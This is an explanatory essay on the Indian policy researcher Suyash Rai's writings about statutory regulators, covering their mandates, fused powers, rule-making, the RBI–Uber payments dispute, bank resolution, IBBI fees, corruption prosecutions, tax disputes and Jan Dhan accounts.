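# Suyash Rai on regulatory state capacity and the design of Indian regulators

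## Who Suyash Rai is and how India builds its regulators

Suyash Rai is an Indian policy researcher who studies how public institutions perform, especially in finance, infrastructure and government budgets. Much of his work concerns regulators. In India, these are mostly statutory regulatory authorities, which are bodies created by an Act of Parliament, at arm's length from the ministries, to oversee a sector such as securities trading or an activity such as competition between firms. Rai has written about them since 2012, while working at research institutes and sitting on government committees.

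Rai's views on how to build a regulator are spread across separate pieces, most of them about a particular law or decision. He does not appear to have published a general theory on the subject.

### Career and writings

Rai studied computer science at Sardar Patel University in Gujarat and then management at the Institute of Rural Management Anand. According to his Carnegie Endowment for International Peace staff profile, *Suyash Rai*, he worked as a manager at ICICI Bank, a large private bank, and at the IFMR Trust, now the Dvara Trust. He later became a fellow at the National Institute of Public Finance and Policy (NIPFP), a Delhi research institute with close ties to the finance ministry, where he worked on financial and infrastructure regulation, fiscal management and public administration. He then moved to Carnegie India, the Indian centre of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think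 tank.

He came closer to drafting policy through two committees. One, under the finance ministry, worked on a code for "resolution", the orderly closure, sale or restructuring of a failing bank or insurer. The other, at the Unique Identification Authority of India, advised on pricing for services built on Aadhaar, the national digital identity system that the agency runs.

His current post is less clear. Carnegie lists him as a former fellow and names no later employer. He signed a blog post in December 2024 as a Carnegie fellow and as a visiting research fellow at the xKDR Forum, a research group, so he presumably left Carnegie after that. The CEPT Research and Development Foundation (CRDF), a non-profit company owned by CEPT University in Ahmedabad, works on planning, housing, water and transport. Its profile page, *Suyash Ramchandra Rai*, gives his title as director, but the biography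 there still places him at Carnegie. The title probably means that he sits on the board. CRDF also gives it to Pritika Hingorani, who runs the Indian arm of another organisation, Artha Global, and to Naishadh Parikh, a corporate executive, and it describes both as board members.

Rai has written blog posts, research papers and longer essays. The Leap Blog, which publishes short pieces on Indian economics and law, lists 21 posts by him between July 2012 and December 2024. The early ones deal with financial regulation, including two from April 2013 on how to define its scope so that Ponzi schemes cannot escape regulation. Later posts cover coal, Uber's dispute with the central bank, the sudden withdrawal of high-value banknotes in 2016, data protection and radio spectrum. *Digital transformation and the paradox of financial inclusion in India* (Rai, 2024) summarises a working paper on Aadhaar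 and bank accounts. His longer essays include Rai (2020), a piece for *Seminar* magazine on how state action affects private firms' investment by changing the cost of capital and the return on it.

Rai also produced "Ideas and Institutions", a now-closed monthly newsletter from Carnegie India's political economy team, with his colleague Anirudh Burman, a specialist in administrative law and public institutions. Some editions carry both names, including *Freeing up Cantonments for Urban Growth* (Rai and Burman, 2023), which combined an essay on military land in cities with a review of research on democratic backsliding.

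A blog post Rai wrote within days of a government decision shows what he thought of that decision, but only hints at what he would say about another regulator. Nobody can safely credit a committee's report to one of its members, and a joint essay commits both writers to its arguments without showing who supplied which one. Rai's colleagues have written far more systematically about regulators than he has. Their work explains the setting in which he wrote, but its arguments can't be attributed to him.

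### Why India created regulators

By the late 1970s, Indian officials made many decisions that firms in a market economy make for themselves, such as what to produce and with which technology. Jaitly and Shah (2026), in *Regulation in India*, describe this as a central planning system. (Akshay Jaitly is a lawyer; Ajay Shah is an economist at the xKDR Forum, where Rai held his visiting fellowship.) The reformers of the 1980s and 1990s wanted to dismantle this system, but not to leave markets entirely alone. Factories pollute people who never agreed to it, sellers of financial products know more than buyers do, and a firm with no rivals can overcharge. Economists call these market failures, and Jaitly and Shah think the purpose of regulation is to address them. When there is a shortage of something like street lighting, which benefits everyone whether they pay or not, they think the state should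 provide it or buy it.

The government had to correct the failures without going back to running the firms. The reformers doubted that the existing departments could do this, so they wanted new bodies staffed by people who understood markets. The model was the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), which oversees the stock market. Montek Ahluwalia, an economist in government, pressed for a securities regulator through the 1980s. The government set up SEBI in 1988 without a statute, under a team from a state-owned development bank. Parliament gave it legal powers in 1992, the year after India began opening its economy broadly to private and foreign business. Regulators for other sectors followed.

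According to an article in ThePrint, an Indian news outlet, another key aim of independent regulators is to shield certain technical decisions from electoral pressure and from interest groups, especially big business. An investor about to build a power station, for example, wants to know that the tariff will not change before the next election.

*India's Regulatory Shift* (2023), a study of five agencies from the Centre for Policy Research, a Delhi think tank, gives a less flattering account. It presents regulation partly as a chance for senior bureaucrats to recast their own power, and argues that older laws and institutions largely shaped the design of each new agency. The two accounts are compatible, because reformers can sincerely want a new kind of organisation and still have to build it from existing officials and statutes.

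Burman and Zaveri (2019), in *Measuring Regulatory Responsiveness in India*, listed fifteen national and state-level regulators or groups of regulators. The table gives the main ones, with their dates and whether, according to Burman and Zaveri, the regulator's own statute required it to consult the public before making rules.

| Regulator | Field | Year | Duty to consult (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
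| Reserve Bank of India (RBI) | Banking, currency | 1934 | No |
| Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) | Securities markets | 1992 | No |
| Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) | Telecommunications | 1997 | Yes |
| Insurance Regulatory and Development Authority | Insurance | 1999 | No |
| Competition Commission of India | Competition | 2002 | No |
| Central Electricity Regulatory Commission | Electricity | 2003 | Yes |
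| Pension Fund Regulatory and Development Authority | Pensions | 2005 | No |
| Food Safety and Standards Authority of India | Food | 2006 | No |
| Airport Economic Regulatory Authority | Airport charges | 2008 | Yes |
| Insolvency and Bankruptcy Board of India (IBBI) | Insolvency | 2016 | Yes |

The regulators' starting dates depend a little on what counts as a beginning. K. P. Krishnan, a former senior civil servant, dates the pension regulator to 2013, the year of its Act (Krishnan 2024, in *Building State Capacity in Regulation Through Performance Evaluation of Regulators*).

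The last column is uneven because India has no general law on how public agencies must make rules. Each regulator follows its own statute, and the statutes differ widely.

Jaitly and Shah think the experiment has mostly disappointed. They think the new bodies have brought back detailed control over products and processes, so that officials decide much of what nominally private firms in electricity or finance do. They point to private investment, noting that the fixed assets of non-financial firms grew quickly between 1991 and 2011 but have done poorly since. This is weak evidence against regulators in particular, because many things changed in India after 2011. Jaitly and Shah concede this, and claim only that intrusive regulation was one of several causes. Their explanation of what went wrong is more useful than the investment data. They argue that the reformers knew what they wanted regulators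 to achieve but had given little thought to the law and administration needed to make an organisation behave that way.

### Three powers in one organisation

That gap is easiest to see in the powers that statutes give regulators. Burman and Krishnan (2019), in *Statutory Regulatory Authorities*, observe that a typical Indian regulator holds legislative power (it writes regulations), executive power (it monitors and supervises firms) and judicial power (it issues orders against them). An invented case shows how the three powers combine.

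Suppose a small firm in Pune, Neem Advisers, sells investment advice through a phone app. The securities regulator issues a regulation requiring every adviser to keep recordings of its client calls for five years. Parliament did not vote on this requirement, but it passed an Act that allows the regulator to make rules to protect investors. Neem must obey the regulation just as it must obey the Act. Lawyers call such rules delegated legislation, which is binding law that a ministry or regulator writes under a power Parliament has granted.

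Two years later, the regulator's officers inspect the firm. They ask for forty recordings, and Neem can produce thirty-one. The founder explains that the other nine clients sent typed messages, which the firm has kept. The officers decide that a typed exchange counts as a call, open an investigation and write a report alleging a breach.

The regulator then sends Neem a show-cause notice, a formal demand that the firm explain why it should not be punished. Another official at the same regulator hears the founder, agrees with the investigators, fines the firm and suspends its registration for six months. A small adviser barred from advising anyone for that long may lose all its clients. Jaitly and Shah compare suspending a firm's business after a faulty process to a death sentence.

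Whether "call" covers a typed message is a real question of interpretation, but the organisation that drafted the word, and whose officers have built a case on it, also decides what it means. This is a problem even if nobody is corrupt or careless. The official who hears the case may be scrupulous, but she works for the same chairman as the investigators and will be their colleague next week. Separation of powers is meant to prevent this by having different people write the rules, enforce them and judge violations.

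A government department may also write rules under an Act and send out inspectors, but to punish Neem it would normally have to persuade a judge who is independent of the department. A minister would also answer in Parliament for the rule and the inspectors' conduct.

Burman and Krishnan note two further differences. Regulators make rules much more often than departments do, because they have to respond to fast-changing markets. Most regulators also face a specialised external appeal body. Firms can appeal SEBI's orders to the Securities Appellate Tribunal, for example, so Neem could do so. That is a serious protection, though a slow one if the suspension takes effect while the appeal is pending.

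Krishnan counts specialisation and swift intervention among the benefits of agencies with this fused design. A body that understands derivatives well enough to write rules for them is also well placed to notice when a trader breaks those rules. If the securities regulator had to wait years for an overloaded court before it could stop a fraud, investors would lose their money in the meantime. So the argument is mostly about how far a regulator can separate its functions internally without losing that speed. The Financial Sector Legislative Reforms Commission, which reported in 2013 on redesigning India's financial laws, took up the same problem.

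### Mandate, capacity and accountability

A regulator's legislative mandate is the set of objectives, scope and powers that its statute gives it. If an Act tells the regulator to protect investors from fraud, Neem can argue that a rule about office furniture lies outside the mandate. If the Act also tells the regulator to develop the industry, almost any rule will fit. Jaitly and Shah therefore want narrow objectives, and offer the standard example of a central bank with an inflation target, because anyone can check whether it has hit the number. *The democratic deficit in regulation making*, a 2018 Business Standard column, recounts Justice Srikrishna's warning, made during the 2013 commission's work, that the laws creating Indian regulators veer into excessive delegation of Parliament's power to make law.

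State capacity is the ability of public bodies to carry out the tasks the law gives them, competently and fairly. It is different from power or size. TRAI has about 300 employees and spends about two billion rupees a year, by Jaitly and Shah's figures, which makes it formidable compared with any outside critic but does not show whether its decisions are good. Rai drew this distinction in the title of a February 2015 blog post, "Going from strong as in scary to strong as in capable".

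Jaitly and Shah argue that a public body becomes capable mainly through restraints on its officials, rather than through better people and more money, the common answer. They reason that an official who can get his way with a threat over the telephone has little need to gather evidence or write a careful order, and in time the organisation loses these skills. In their view, having to give reasons that a tribunal will read forces officials to develop them. Burman and Zaveri offer some support for this. They scored SEBI, the RBI, TRAI and the airport regulator on how they consulted the public between January 2014 and April 2016. Scores were generally low, but they were higher for regulators whose statutes imposed stricter consultation duties. Four regulators are too few to rule out other explanations, such as the habits of a sector, but the pattern is what one would expect if legal duties shape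 conduct.

Accountability is a regulator's duty to explain its conduct to Parliament, the courts and the public, and to face consequences. Regulators must typically lay their regulations before Parliament, which may change or annul them, but Krishnan could find no instance in which either house had done so. Between 1999 and 2022, the two parliamentary committees that examine delegated legislation reviewed a total of seventeen regulations from all the specialised regulators, while SEBI alone has issued more than 600 since 1992. Much of what binds firms never reaches Parliament. Burman and Zaveri point out that SEBI must lay its regulations there, but not its circulars, general orders and guidelines, which are equally binding.

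The national auditor checks regulators' accounts, but no statute requires it to examine how well they do their work. Krishnan proposes a published, independent evaluation of every regulator, covering its internal governance, the quality of its procedures and the state of the market it oversees. When he wrote in 2024, only the insolvency board had commissioned and published one.

More accountability to Parliament need not mean more obedience to ministers, though in practice the two are hard to separate. Kelkar and Mehta (2022), in *The core issues for regulators in India are inadequate autonomy*, complain that ministries regularly interfere with regulators that are supposed to be independent. They contrast this with Brazil's telecommunications agency, which answers to no ministry and where the senate must approve the president's choices for the governing council. Krishnan is more cautious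 about separating regulators from the government. A regulator needs its own money and staff, but it also has to keep its policy consistent with the government's, and he doubts that the boundary can ever be absolute.

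## Financial regulators: mandates, rule-making and separated powers

Rai's most detailed criticism of a regulator concerns how the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) treated Uber's card payments. In 2014, Uber passengers in India could leave the car without stopping to pay because the firm charged a card it had on file. The RBI, which regulates payments as well as banks, required a second proof of identity for online card payments, often a one-time password sent to the customer's phone. Uber avoided this requirement by routing payments through a bank abroad, since the rule exempted payments that left the country. On 22 August 2014, the RBI ordered firms to end the practice by 31 October.

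Two days later Rai and Shah (2014), in *Shutting down Uber in India was unwise*, criticised both the order and the rule behind it. They object mainly that the RBI required the same check for a taxi fare as for a large purchase. If payment firms had to answer for their security failures, they argue, the firms would look for cheaper ways to prevent fraud and could match the check to the risk. The RBI's rule did not let them do this. Rai and Shah compare the rule to making everyone chain their wallets to their clothes to stop pickpockets. They also suspect that officials ban risky payments because this is easier than catching fraudsters.

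They put losses from card, cash-machine and internet-banking fraud at about 520 million rupees in 2012, compared with roughly 2.4 trillion rupees a year in card payments in shops. The checks may be one reason the losses were so small, so the figures don't prove that the checks were excessive.

Rai and Shah's remedy is a rule-making process fixed by law. A regulator would have to list several options, estimate the costs and benefits of each for the whole economy, and choose the most efficient. Later it would review the rule's effects. For card payments, one option would be to prescribe the technology and another to hold firms responsible for keeping payments safe. Having to compare the two would at least have made the RBI consider small payments separately.

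Raghuram Rajan, then the RBI's governor, replied that the RBI would not let firms break a rule merely because an innovation was "cool". Rai and Shah (2014) answer in *RBI vs. Uber, continued* that a policeman may say this about the penal code, which he did not write, but the RBI wrote the payments rule and could change it. They add that regulators exist because there is value in merging legislative, executive and quasi-judicial powers in one organisation. Their reasoning seems to be that a body which enforces its own rules can see where they fail and has no excuse for leaving them unchanged.

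Rai and Shah objected that the RBI's order named two Acts without citing the provisions that firms had broken, and then gave the firms time to adjust instead of penalising anyone. They wanted a show-cause notice, evidence and, if the evidence was good enough, a fine, so they were not asking the RBI to excuse Uber. They proposed that the RBI meanwhile close the loophole on the same day that it let customers waive the second check on small payments. This second post is stronger than the first because it does not depend on the fraud figures. In May 2015 the RBI dropped the second check for payments of up to 2,000 rupees, but only on contactless cards, which almost nobody in India then had.

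### Rules under other names

A duty to justify regulations does little if a regulator can issue the same command as a "circular" or a "guideline". In *Difficulties with Special Guidance and General Guidance in the IFC*, Rai and four co-authors (Burman, Datta et al., 2014) found this weakness in the draft Indian Financial Code (IFC), which they otherwise admired. The Financial Sector Legislative Reforms Commission (FSLRC) wrote the draft, which would have made regulators act only through formal regulations, but two of its clauses also let them publish guidance. Special guidance would answer one firm's question about its own transaction, while general guidance would explain the law to everyone.

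The authors expected officials to prefer guidance to regulations because the draft required no cost-benefit analysis for guidance. They cited the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration adopted half as many regulations through the formal procedure in the mid-1990s as in the early 1980s, though that fall could have other causes. They wanted to delete special guidance and restrict general guidance to collecting existing rules and orders. Under their proposal, a tribunal would strike out any regulation disguised as guidance, and anyone could petition a regulator to change a rule and receive a published answer.

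The deletion has a drawback. Seven months later, Rai and Shah complained that the RBI's order left payment firms unsure what it had forbidden, and such firms would like to be able to ask. The five authors would presumably reply that clearer regulations make the question unnecessary, but new business models tend to produce cases that no drafter foresaw.

### A second agency for failing banks

Banks supplied about 45 per cent of the borrowing of India's non-financial firms in March 2016, according to Rai's 2019 chapter on banking regulation, so a bank failure does damage well beyond the bank. Rai (2017), in *Movement on the law for the Resolution Corporation*, argues that India handles such failures badly. The regulator that licensed a bank and vouched for its safety must also decide when the bank has failed. It is slow to admit its mistake, and the losses grow while it waits. It can force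 a merger or wind a firm up but do little in between, and it cannot use either power on the state-owned commercial banks. The process can last more than a decade.

Governments that fear a messy bank failure tend to rescue the bank with public money. Regulators may keep new banks out, which protects existing ones from competition. Rai thinks both responses encourage banks to take more risk.

His remedy was the Financial Resolution and Deposit Insurance Bill of 2017, which proposed an independent Resolution Corporation. A bank's regulator would stay in charge while the bank was healthy or only weakening. If attempts at recovery failed, the corporation could give the bank instructions and protect its assets. Once the bank had failed, the corporation would take over and usually sell it, whole or in parts, by competitive bidding. Rai welcomed the friction between the two agencies as a check on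 a regulator's incompetence or leniency.

Rai's position here can be reconciled with the seemingly opposite Uber argument, where he and Shah saw value in keeping powers together, if the test for separating powers is conflict of interest. A regulator that both writes and enforces rules can use what it learns from each task in the other, but a supervisor has a reason to conceal the failure of a bank it supervised. This is an inference, because Rai does not discuss the two cases together.

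Rai had sat on the finance ministry committee that worked on the resolution code he was defending. He thought passing the law would not be enough, because India had no organisation with the necessary skills. He noted that the Canadian authority had fewer than 100 staff, while the American one had more than 10,000. India would have to choose between a small body that hired help in a crisis and a large one that could manage alone.

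The government tabled the bill in August 2017 and withdrew it a year later, according to Vidhi, a legal policy institute. The RBI, the insurance regulator and the banking industry had all objected, according to Mondaq, a legal commentary site. Savers were also alarmed because the bill allowed a "bail-in", which rescues a bank by reducing what it owes its creditors, including depositors. Deposit insurance then covered only 100,000 rupees per person, according to PRS Legislative Research, which explains bills to legislators. BasisPoint Insight's *Why India Still Lacks a Credible Framework to Resolve Failing Banks* blames policymakers for underestimating how much the system depends on trust.

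Rai described bail-in mainly as turning junior debt into shares, and he cited America's record of more than 600 bank failures since 2008 without a run. The run on Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 undermined this example. Even in 2017, the example showed only how savers behave when they already trust a system, and Indian savers had not yet seen theirs work.

In *Central Banks Like RBI Tend to ‘Build an Empire’*, Rai (2019) takes up the philosopher John Anderson's suggestion to ask what conflicts an institution is the scene of, instead of what purpose it serves. Rai traces the RBI's many conflicts to its expansive role. One concerned the large surplus it earns from issuing currency. The RBI sets part of this surplus aside as reserves before paying the government a dividend, so setting aside more leaves the government with less to spend.

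### The commission's code and the 2018 paper

Rai's criticisms are part of a larger programme, and other people wrote its main texts. The Financial Sector Legislative Reforms Commission (FSLRC), chaired by the retired Supreme Court judge B. N. Srikrishna, worked from 2011 to 2013 on replacing India's financial laws with a single code. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) counted nine areas in the draft code, including consumer protection, the resolution of failed firms, monetary policy and capital controls. Parliament has not enacted the code.

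The fullest defence of its approach to regulators is *Building State capacity for regulation in India* (2018), by Shubho Roy, Shah, Srikrishna and the lawyer Somasekhar Sundaresan. They treat the statute as a contract between Parliament, which wants something done, and officials, who may prefer to do less. If the statute specifies little, officials are free to follow their own preferences. They therefore want the law to include about 140 sections of procedure, and point out that Parliament uses some 40,000 words to set out criminal procedure instead of letting the police write their own.

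India's payments law makes the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) the authority for regulating payment systems but names no result that it must achieve, so no one can say the RBI has failed. In other areas, the RBI has too many aims. It must sell government debt at low interest rates and also control inflation, which may require high rates.

The board in their example has nine members, of whom five are independent, three are managers and one represents the ministry. Only the board may issue a regulation. Staff must first document the problem, show that it is a market failure within the regulator's remit, and publish a draft with a cost-benefit analysis. They then respond to public comments before the board votes. After about three years, the regulator checks whether the regulation worked.

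Roy and colleagues would keep the three powers in one organisation, as Rai and Shah would, but separate them within it. The officers who hear cases would play no part in writing rules or investigating firms, and displeasing investigators could not harm their careers. The regulator would have to give written reasons and a hearing when it refused a licence, just as when it imposed a punishment. Inspectors would follow a published manual, and the regulator would report how long its investigations took and how often it won on appeal.

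Their best evidence comes from SEBI, the securities regulator. From 1995 firms could appeal some of its penalties to a tribunal, and from 1999 they could appeal all of its orders. The authors say this scrutiny forced SEBI to investigate and reason better. They knew the institution well, but they give no measure of quality before and after, so the claim rests largely on their judgment.

Rai agrees with most of this where his subjects overlap with theirs. He and Shah ask for the same cost-benefit analysis and later review, and Roy and colleagues cite the second Uber post as an example of regulators behaving like central planners. Rai and Shah open *Going from strong as in scary to strong as in capable* (2015) by asking how to design laws, agencies, processes and accountability so that the state performs well, a question the 2018 paper answers at length.

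The differences are mostly of emphasis. Rai and Shah treat a show-cause notice as the start of fair enforcement, while Roy and colleagues complain that in practice such notices presume guilt, often without showing the accused the evidence. In his article on the Resolution Corporation, Rai worries about attracting skilled people to a government agency. Roy and colleagues are impatient with talk of recruitment because they think good people fail in badly designed organisations. The Uber posts and the resolution article leave out the make-up of boards and the independence of the officers who judge cases, which are central to the 2018 design.

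### The bankruptcy regulator's fees

The Insolvency and Bankruptcy Board of India (IBBI) oversees the professionals who manage bankrupt companies and the information utilities that keep authenticated records of debts. In 2022, fees covered only a fifth of its budget, and government grants covered most of the rest. The IBBI argued in a discussion paper that it should gradually recover all or part of its costs from fees and charges.

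Anirudh Burman alone signed the analysis of the fee plan in the Carnegie Endowment newsletter *Proposed Fee Increases by India's Bankruptcy Regulator* (2022). Rai contributed a review of a book on populism to that edition, so the analysis is evidence of Burman's views, not Rai's.

The IBBI proposed to double the registration fee for insolvency professionals and quadruple it for their firms. Annual fees for both would rise eightfold. An information utility would owe 20 per cent of its revenue annually, or 10 per cent on revenue above one billion rupees. A utility with revenue of 500 million rupees would therefore owe 100 million, nearly half of the 217 million rupee gap between the IBBI's fee income and its spending in 2021–22.

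Parliament created the IBBI through the bankruptcy code, but the IBBI drafts the regulations that set its own charges and then spends the proceeds. Discussing a similar dispute at SEBI in *Regulatory fee or unjust enrichment?*, Krishnan (2024) writes that the usual limit is that a regulator may charge for services but may not impose a tax-like levy to build up a surplus. A percentage of revenue is not automatically a tax, and the FSLRC itself allowed fees that vary with the number or value of transactions. But nobody could tell whether 20 per cent bore any relation to the cost of supervising a utility.

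Burman's main complaint is that the paper did not adequately justify the change in fees. It gave no costs to support the change and did not say whether one group would subsidise another. It examined the effect on the IBBI's finances but not on the people who would pay, although the IBBI's own regulations require a full economic analysis. He suggests phasing the change in over three to five years and charging directly for work such as inspections. He also describes how a British housing regulator handled the same problem in 2014, starting by asking whether it should charge fees at all.

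The available checks were weak or slow. The IBBI had adopted its rule-making procedure itself, and Roy and colleagues had warned in 2018 that a later management could drop such commitments because they were not in the statute. The remaining check was the courts. ELP's *IBBI proposes ‘regulation fee’ on corporate insolvency resolution plans* (2022) reported that the IBBI had also proposed a fee of 0.25 per cent on the value of approved rescue plans, and a "regulatory fee" in corporate insolvency cases became Regulation 31A. Companies asked the Bombay High Court to strike that regulation down as beyond the IBBI's powers. The judgment, by Pitale (2026), came in August 2026, four years after the proposal, and TaxGuru's *Bombay HC Upholds IBBI Regulation 31A Levying Regulatory Fee in CIRP* (2026) reported that it upheld the fee. Courts can decide whether a regulator has the power to charge a fee,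 but they mostly leave the merits of the fee to the process that Burman found inadequate.

### How regulators make rules now

In October 2013 the financial regulators agreed to follow the FSLRC's procedures voluntarily. Roy and colleagues estimated that compliance was close to zero five years later. Since then, all six regulators in the table have adopted some written procedure of their own. *Regulating the regulators* (Aggarwal and Sane, 2026) compares these procedures.

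| Regulator | Form of procedure | Analysis required | Review of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance regulator | Non-binding note, 2016 | Problem and intent | Not mentioned |
| IBBI | Regulations, 2018 | Problem, costs and benefits | Every 3 years |
| International financial centres regulator | Regulations, 2021 and 2025 | Problem and intent | Every 5 years |
| Pension regulator | Regulations, 2024 | Problem, costs and benefits | No set interval |
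| SEBI | Regulations, 2025 | Intent only | No set interval |
| RBI | Non-binding policy, 2025 | Impact assessment | Every 5 to 7 years |

They then picked one 2025 consultation document at random from each of the six regulators. None contained a cost-benefit analysis or considered an alternative to regulation, and every regulator broke at least one of its own requirements. Only the insurance regulator named the legal provision that allowed it to act. The pension regulator gave the best explanation of the problem it wanted to address, but did not attach the draft rule on which it wanted comments. The sample is small, but a failure common to all six documents is unlikely to be due to chance.

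The volume of rules makes this matter more. SEBI's annual report for 2024–25, which Aggarwal and Sane cite, lists 154 "policy measures" and 104 consultation papers. That year SEBI amended its regulations 61 times, issued one new set of regulations and published 14 master circulars. The RBI's directions, like SEBI's circulars, need not go before Parliament. ThePrint noted that this applied to the directions behind the RBI's circular of 12 February 2018 on defaulting borrowers.

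These results cast some doubt on the view that written duties produce capable regulators. The IBBI and the pension regulator bound themselves to analyse costs and benefits, but neither did so. Roy and colleagues could answer that a regulator which writes its own duties can also ignore them, and that they always wanted Parliament to write them. The Securities Markets Code Bill of 2025 would partly test this answer by putting public consultation and periodic review into SEBI's governing statute. SEBI's regulations already require both, so the bill's benefit would be to stop SEBI from repealing these requirements itself. The code was still a proposal when Aggarwal and Sane wrote in September 2026.

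### Can design take politics out of regulation?

Arkaja Singh, an Indian policy researcher, makes the more basic objection that nobody can depoliticise regulation and that tight limits on regulators shut out social claims. The RBI's targets for socially useful lending are an example. Roy and colleagues list them among the tasks that blur the RBI's purpose, but to a farmer who needs credit they may be the most valuable thing it does. Cost-benefit analysis can also shut out such claims, since a rule may raise total income while the poor bear its costs. The resolution bill fits Singh's point too, because its designers had an answer to the technical problem but lost to depositors who did not trust them.

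The best reply is that the programme leaves more room for politics than the objection implies. In the design of Roy and colleagues, the ministry appoints every board member, keeps a seat on the board and takes a view on every regulation. Ministers must stay out of individual licences, investigations and orders, where private pressure from a powerful firm does most harm. The FSLRC's draft gave "development and redistribution" its own part, so it accepted social aims as legitimate. Putting those aims in the statute lets voters see who chose them. A vague mandate gives farmers no right to credit, and it leaves officials with discretion that large firms are usually better placed than farmers to influence.

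This answers the criticism about mandates better than the one about access. A small borrower is unlikely to read 104 consultation papers a year, and Parliament, which is supposed to represent people who don't, has rarely examined regulations. Petitions like those Rai and his four co-authors proposed would help a little, because they let people raise complaints that the regulator had not thought to consult on. But they would mainly help people with the time and knowledge to write one.

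## Limits on state capacity: corruption law, tax disputes and bank accounts

Besides regulators, Rai has written about prosecutors, tax officers and state-owned banks. Three essays he wrote alone for "Ideas and Institutions" each describe a case in which the law or a minister gives officials a strong power or a demanding target, but the officials lack the skill, time or freedom to use the power well or meet the target. One can infer from the essays that a state's powers should not exceed its capacity, though Rai does not state this as a general rule.

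### Prosecuting officials

The newsletter's first issue, *Corruption and Development in India* (Rai and Burman, 2022), opened with Rai's essay on the Prevention of Corruption Act, the main law against corruption by public servants. Using a legal database, Rai counts 800 cases under the Act in the 1990s, 2,096 in the 2000s and 6,978 in the 2010s. He writes that corruption may have grown, people may have found it easier to report after the Right to Information Act of 2005, or governments may have become keener to prosecute. The last is quite possible, since no court can start a case under the Act without government approval.

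Rai worries about what prosecution does to officials who take no bribes. Indian business law imposes more requirements on firms than anyone can sensibly enforce. Thousands of its clauses carry prison terms, even for filing a report late, and one law makes it much more expensive to hire workers from another state than local ones. Governments still want investment, so officials make exceptions, which Rai calls deals. Some officials sell these exceptions, while others just want to get a factory built. Until 2018, the Prevention of Corruption Act barely distinguished between the two, because an official committed a crime by obtaining a financial advantage for anyone "without any public interest", even if the official got nothing in return.

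Suppose a district official lets a garment maker start work while two minor registrations are pending. Nobody will ask about the exception if the factory prospers, but if it fails and a rival complains, a prosecutor can ask what public interest the exception served. The official is therefore safest not making a decision. Rai cites the government's allocation of coal blocks to companies as a real example of deals that went wrong and then looked corrupt. Parliament repealed the provision that allowed such prosecutions in 2018 after civil servants protested, but by then some had gone to jail in prominent cases in which nobody accused them of enriching themselves. Acquittals also take years in India, so officials have reason to avoid even a weak accusation.

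Rai's data do not show that officials became more timid. He reports that about 70 per cent of the cases citing the repealed provision date from 2010 onwards, but so do about 71 per cent of all the cases he counts under the Act, taking the 2010s alone. Prosecutors therefore seem to have used this provision more only because they used the whole Act more. He has no figures on whether officials approved fewer projects. The essay ends with questions, including whether prosecution has discouraged useful deals and whether it has moved deal-making to the central government, to the benefit of a few firms.

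Rai would rather reduce the need for exceptions by building administrative capacity and cutting back unreasonable laws. The government had repealed many old laws since 2015, but he points out that most were amending Acts, whose changes stay in force after the Acts are repealed. The year-end summary *The Best From Ideas and Institutions 2022* (Rai and Burman, 2022) describes the setting as "draconian laws coupled with moderate state capacity". The essay itself had called that capacity "relatively weak", and neither phrase is based on a measurement.

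### Tax demands that fail in court

A former finance minister told Rai that tax revenue depended on how many meetings he held at regional tax offices and how sternly he spoke there. Officers under this pressure can audit a firm and demand more tax. Rai's 2022 essay for Carnegie India, *A Big Picture View of Income Tax Disputes in India*, traces what happens to such demands. In 2019, the extra tax demanded after audits equalled 41 per cent of tax collections in India, compared with an average of 5.5 per cent across 50 countries in an OECD report.

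Many taxpayers go to court, and the tax department usually loses. It won on more than half of the contested issues in only 11.5 per cent of cases in 2015 and 13.5 per cent in 2017. The average across the countries reporting to the OECD was 66 per cent in 2015 and over 70 per cent in the next two years. By 2020–21, more direct tax was in dispute than the government collected that year.

The win rate is strong evidence that many of the demands were unreasonable. Rai allows that the department may argue its cases badly, but poor advocacy alone is unlikely to explain losing nearly nine cases in ten. The rate is weaker evidence about demands that taxpayers paid without contesting them. Some of those were probably justified, and others were cheaper to pay than to dispute. The comparison between disputed tax and annual revenue is also weaker evidence, because disputes pile up over many years in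 slow courts and revenue was low in 2020–21.

Rai also blames weaker legal checks. Changes to the law in 2017 let tax officers withhold their reasons for a search even from the appeal tribunal, and let the officer in charge freeze property for up to six months with a senior's approval. These changes may have added to the later rise in disputes, but they cannot explain the win rate, which was already dismal in 2015, or the first surge in disputes in the early 2010s. Pressure to meet revenue targets better fits the timing. That pressure may have been misplaced, since the government's own Economic Survey for 2015–16 found that India's direct tax collection was in line with countries at a similar income.

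The government has mostly tried to clear the backlog with settlement schemes, under which the taxpayer pays part of the disputed tax even if the department appealed. Rai thinks this attracts mainly people who expect to lose or can't afford to go on. The latest scheme had dealt with about 5 per cent of the tax in dispute. He also asks whether India could use advance rulings more, which tell a taxpayer beforehand how the law applies. This is in some tension with the 2014 proposal, which he co-signed, to stop financial regulators from answering a firm's question about its own transaction. He may think the danger is smaller in tax, where Parliament writes more of the rules.

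The columnist Mihir Sharma made a similar complaint about a later redraft of the tax code. In *India needs to win over taxpayers not tyrannise them*, he argues that the law still puts the state's revenue ahead of the taxpayer's rights.

### Bank accounts that nobody uses

In August 2014 the government launched the Pradhan Mantri Jan Dhan Yojana, or Jan Dhan, a scheme to give every household a basic bank account. The World Bank's Global Findex survey found that 35 per cent of Indians over fifteen had an account in 2011 and 78 per cent in 2021. Rai's essay in *Financial Inclusion and Digital Transformation in India* (Rai and Burman, 2023) compares this with seventy other middle-income countries, where the median rose from 29.5 to 56.5 per cent.

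However, 35 per cent of India's account holders had not deposited or withdrawn money for a year. The median was 6.5 per cent, and the next highest figure was Nepal's 26 per cent. Tiwari and Wright (2023), in *Account inactivity in India*, estimate that this affected about 273 million Indians. Just over half of Indian adults had an account in use, which was below the median. Rai concludes that India's progress was "creditable but not exceptional". This is fair when account opening and use are considered together, but a little harsh on opening alone, since only Senegal, Gabon, Lesotho and Moldova in his table gained more percentage points than India.

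Rai's explanation starts with the government's target, which pressed banks, mostly state-owned ones, to open accounts in huge numbers. Aadhaar helped because many people had no identity document of their own. Agents with handheld devices also helped because they could open accounts far from any branch. A year later, almost half the accounts were empty. When ministers began asking about active accounts, some bankers reportedly deposited one rupee in each empty account.

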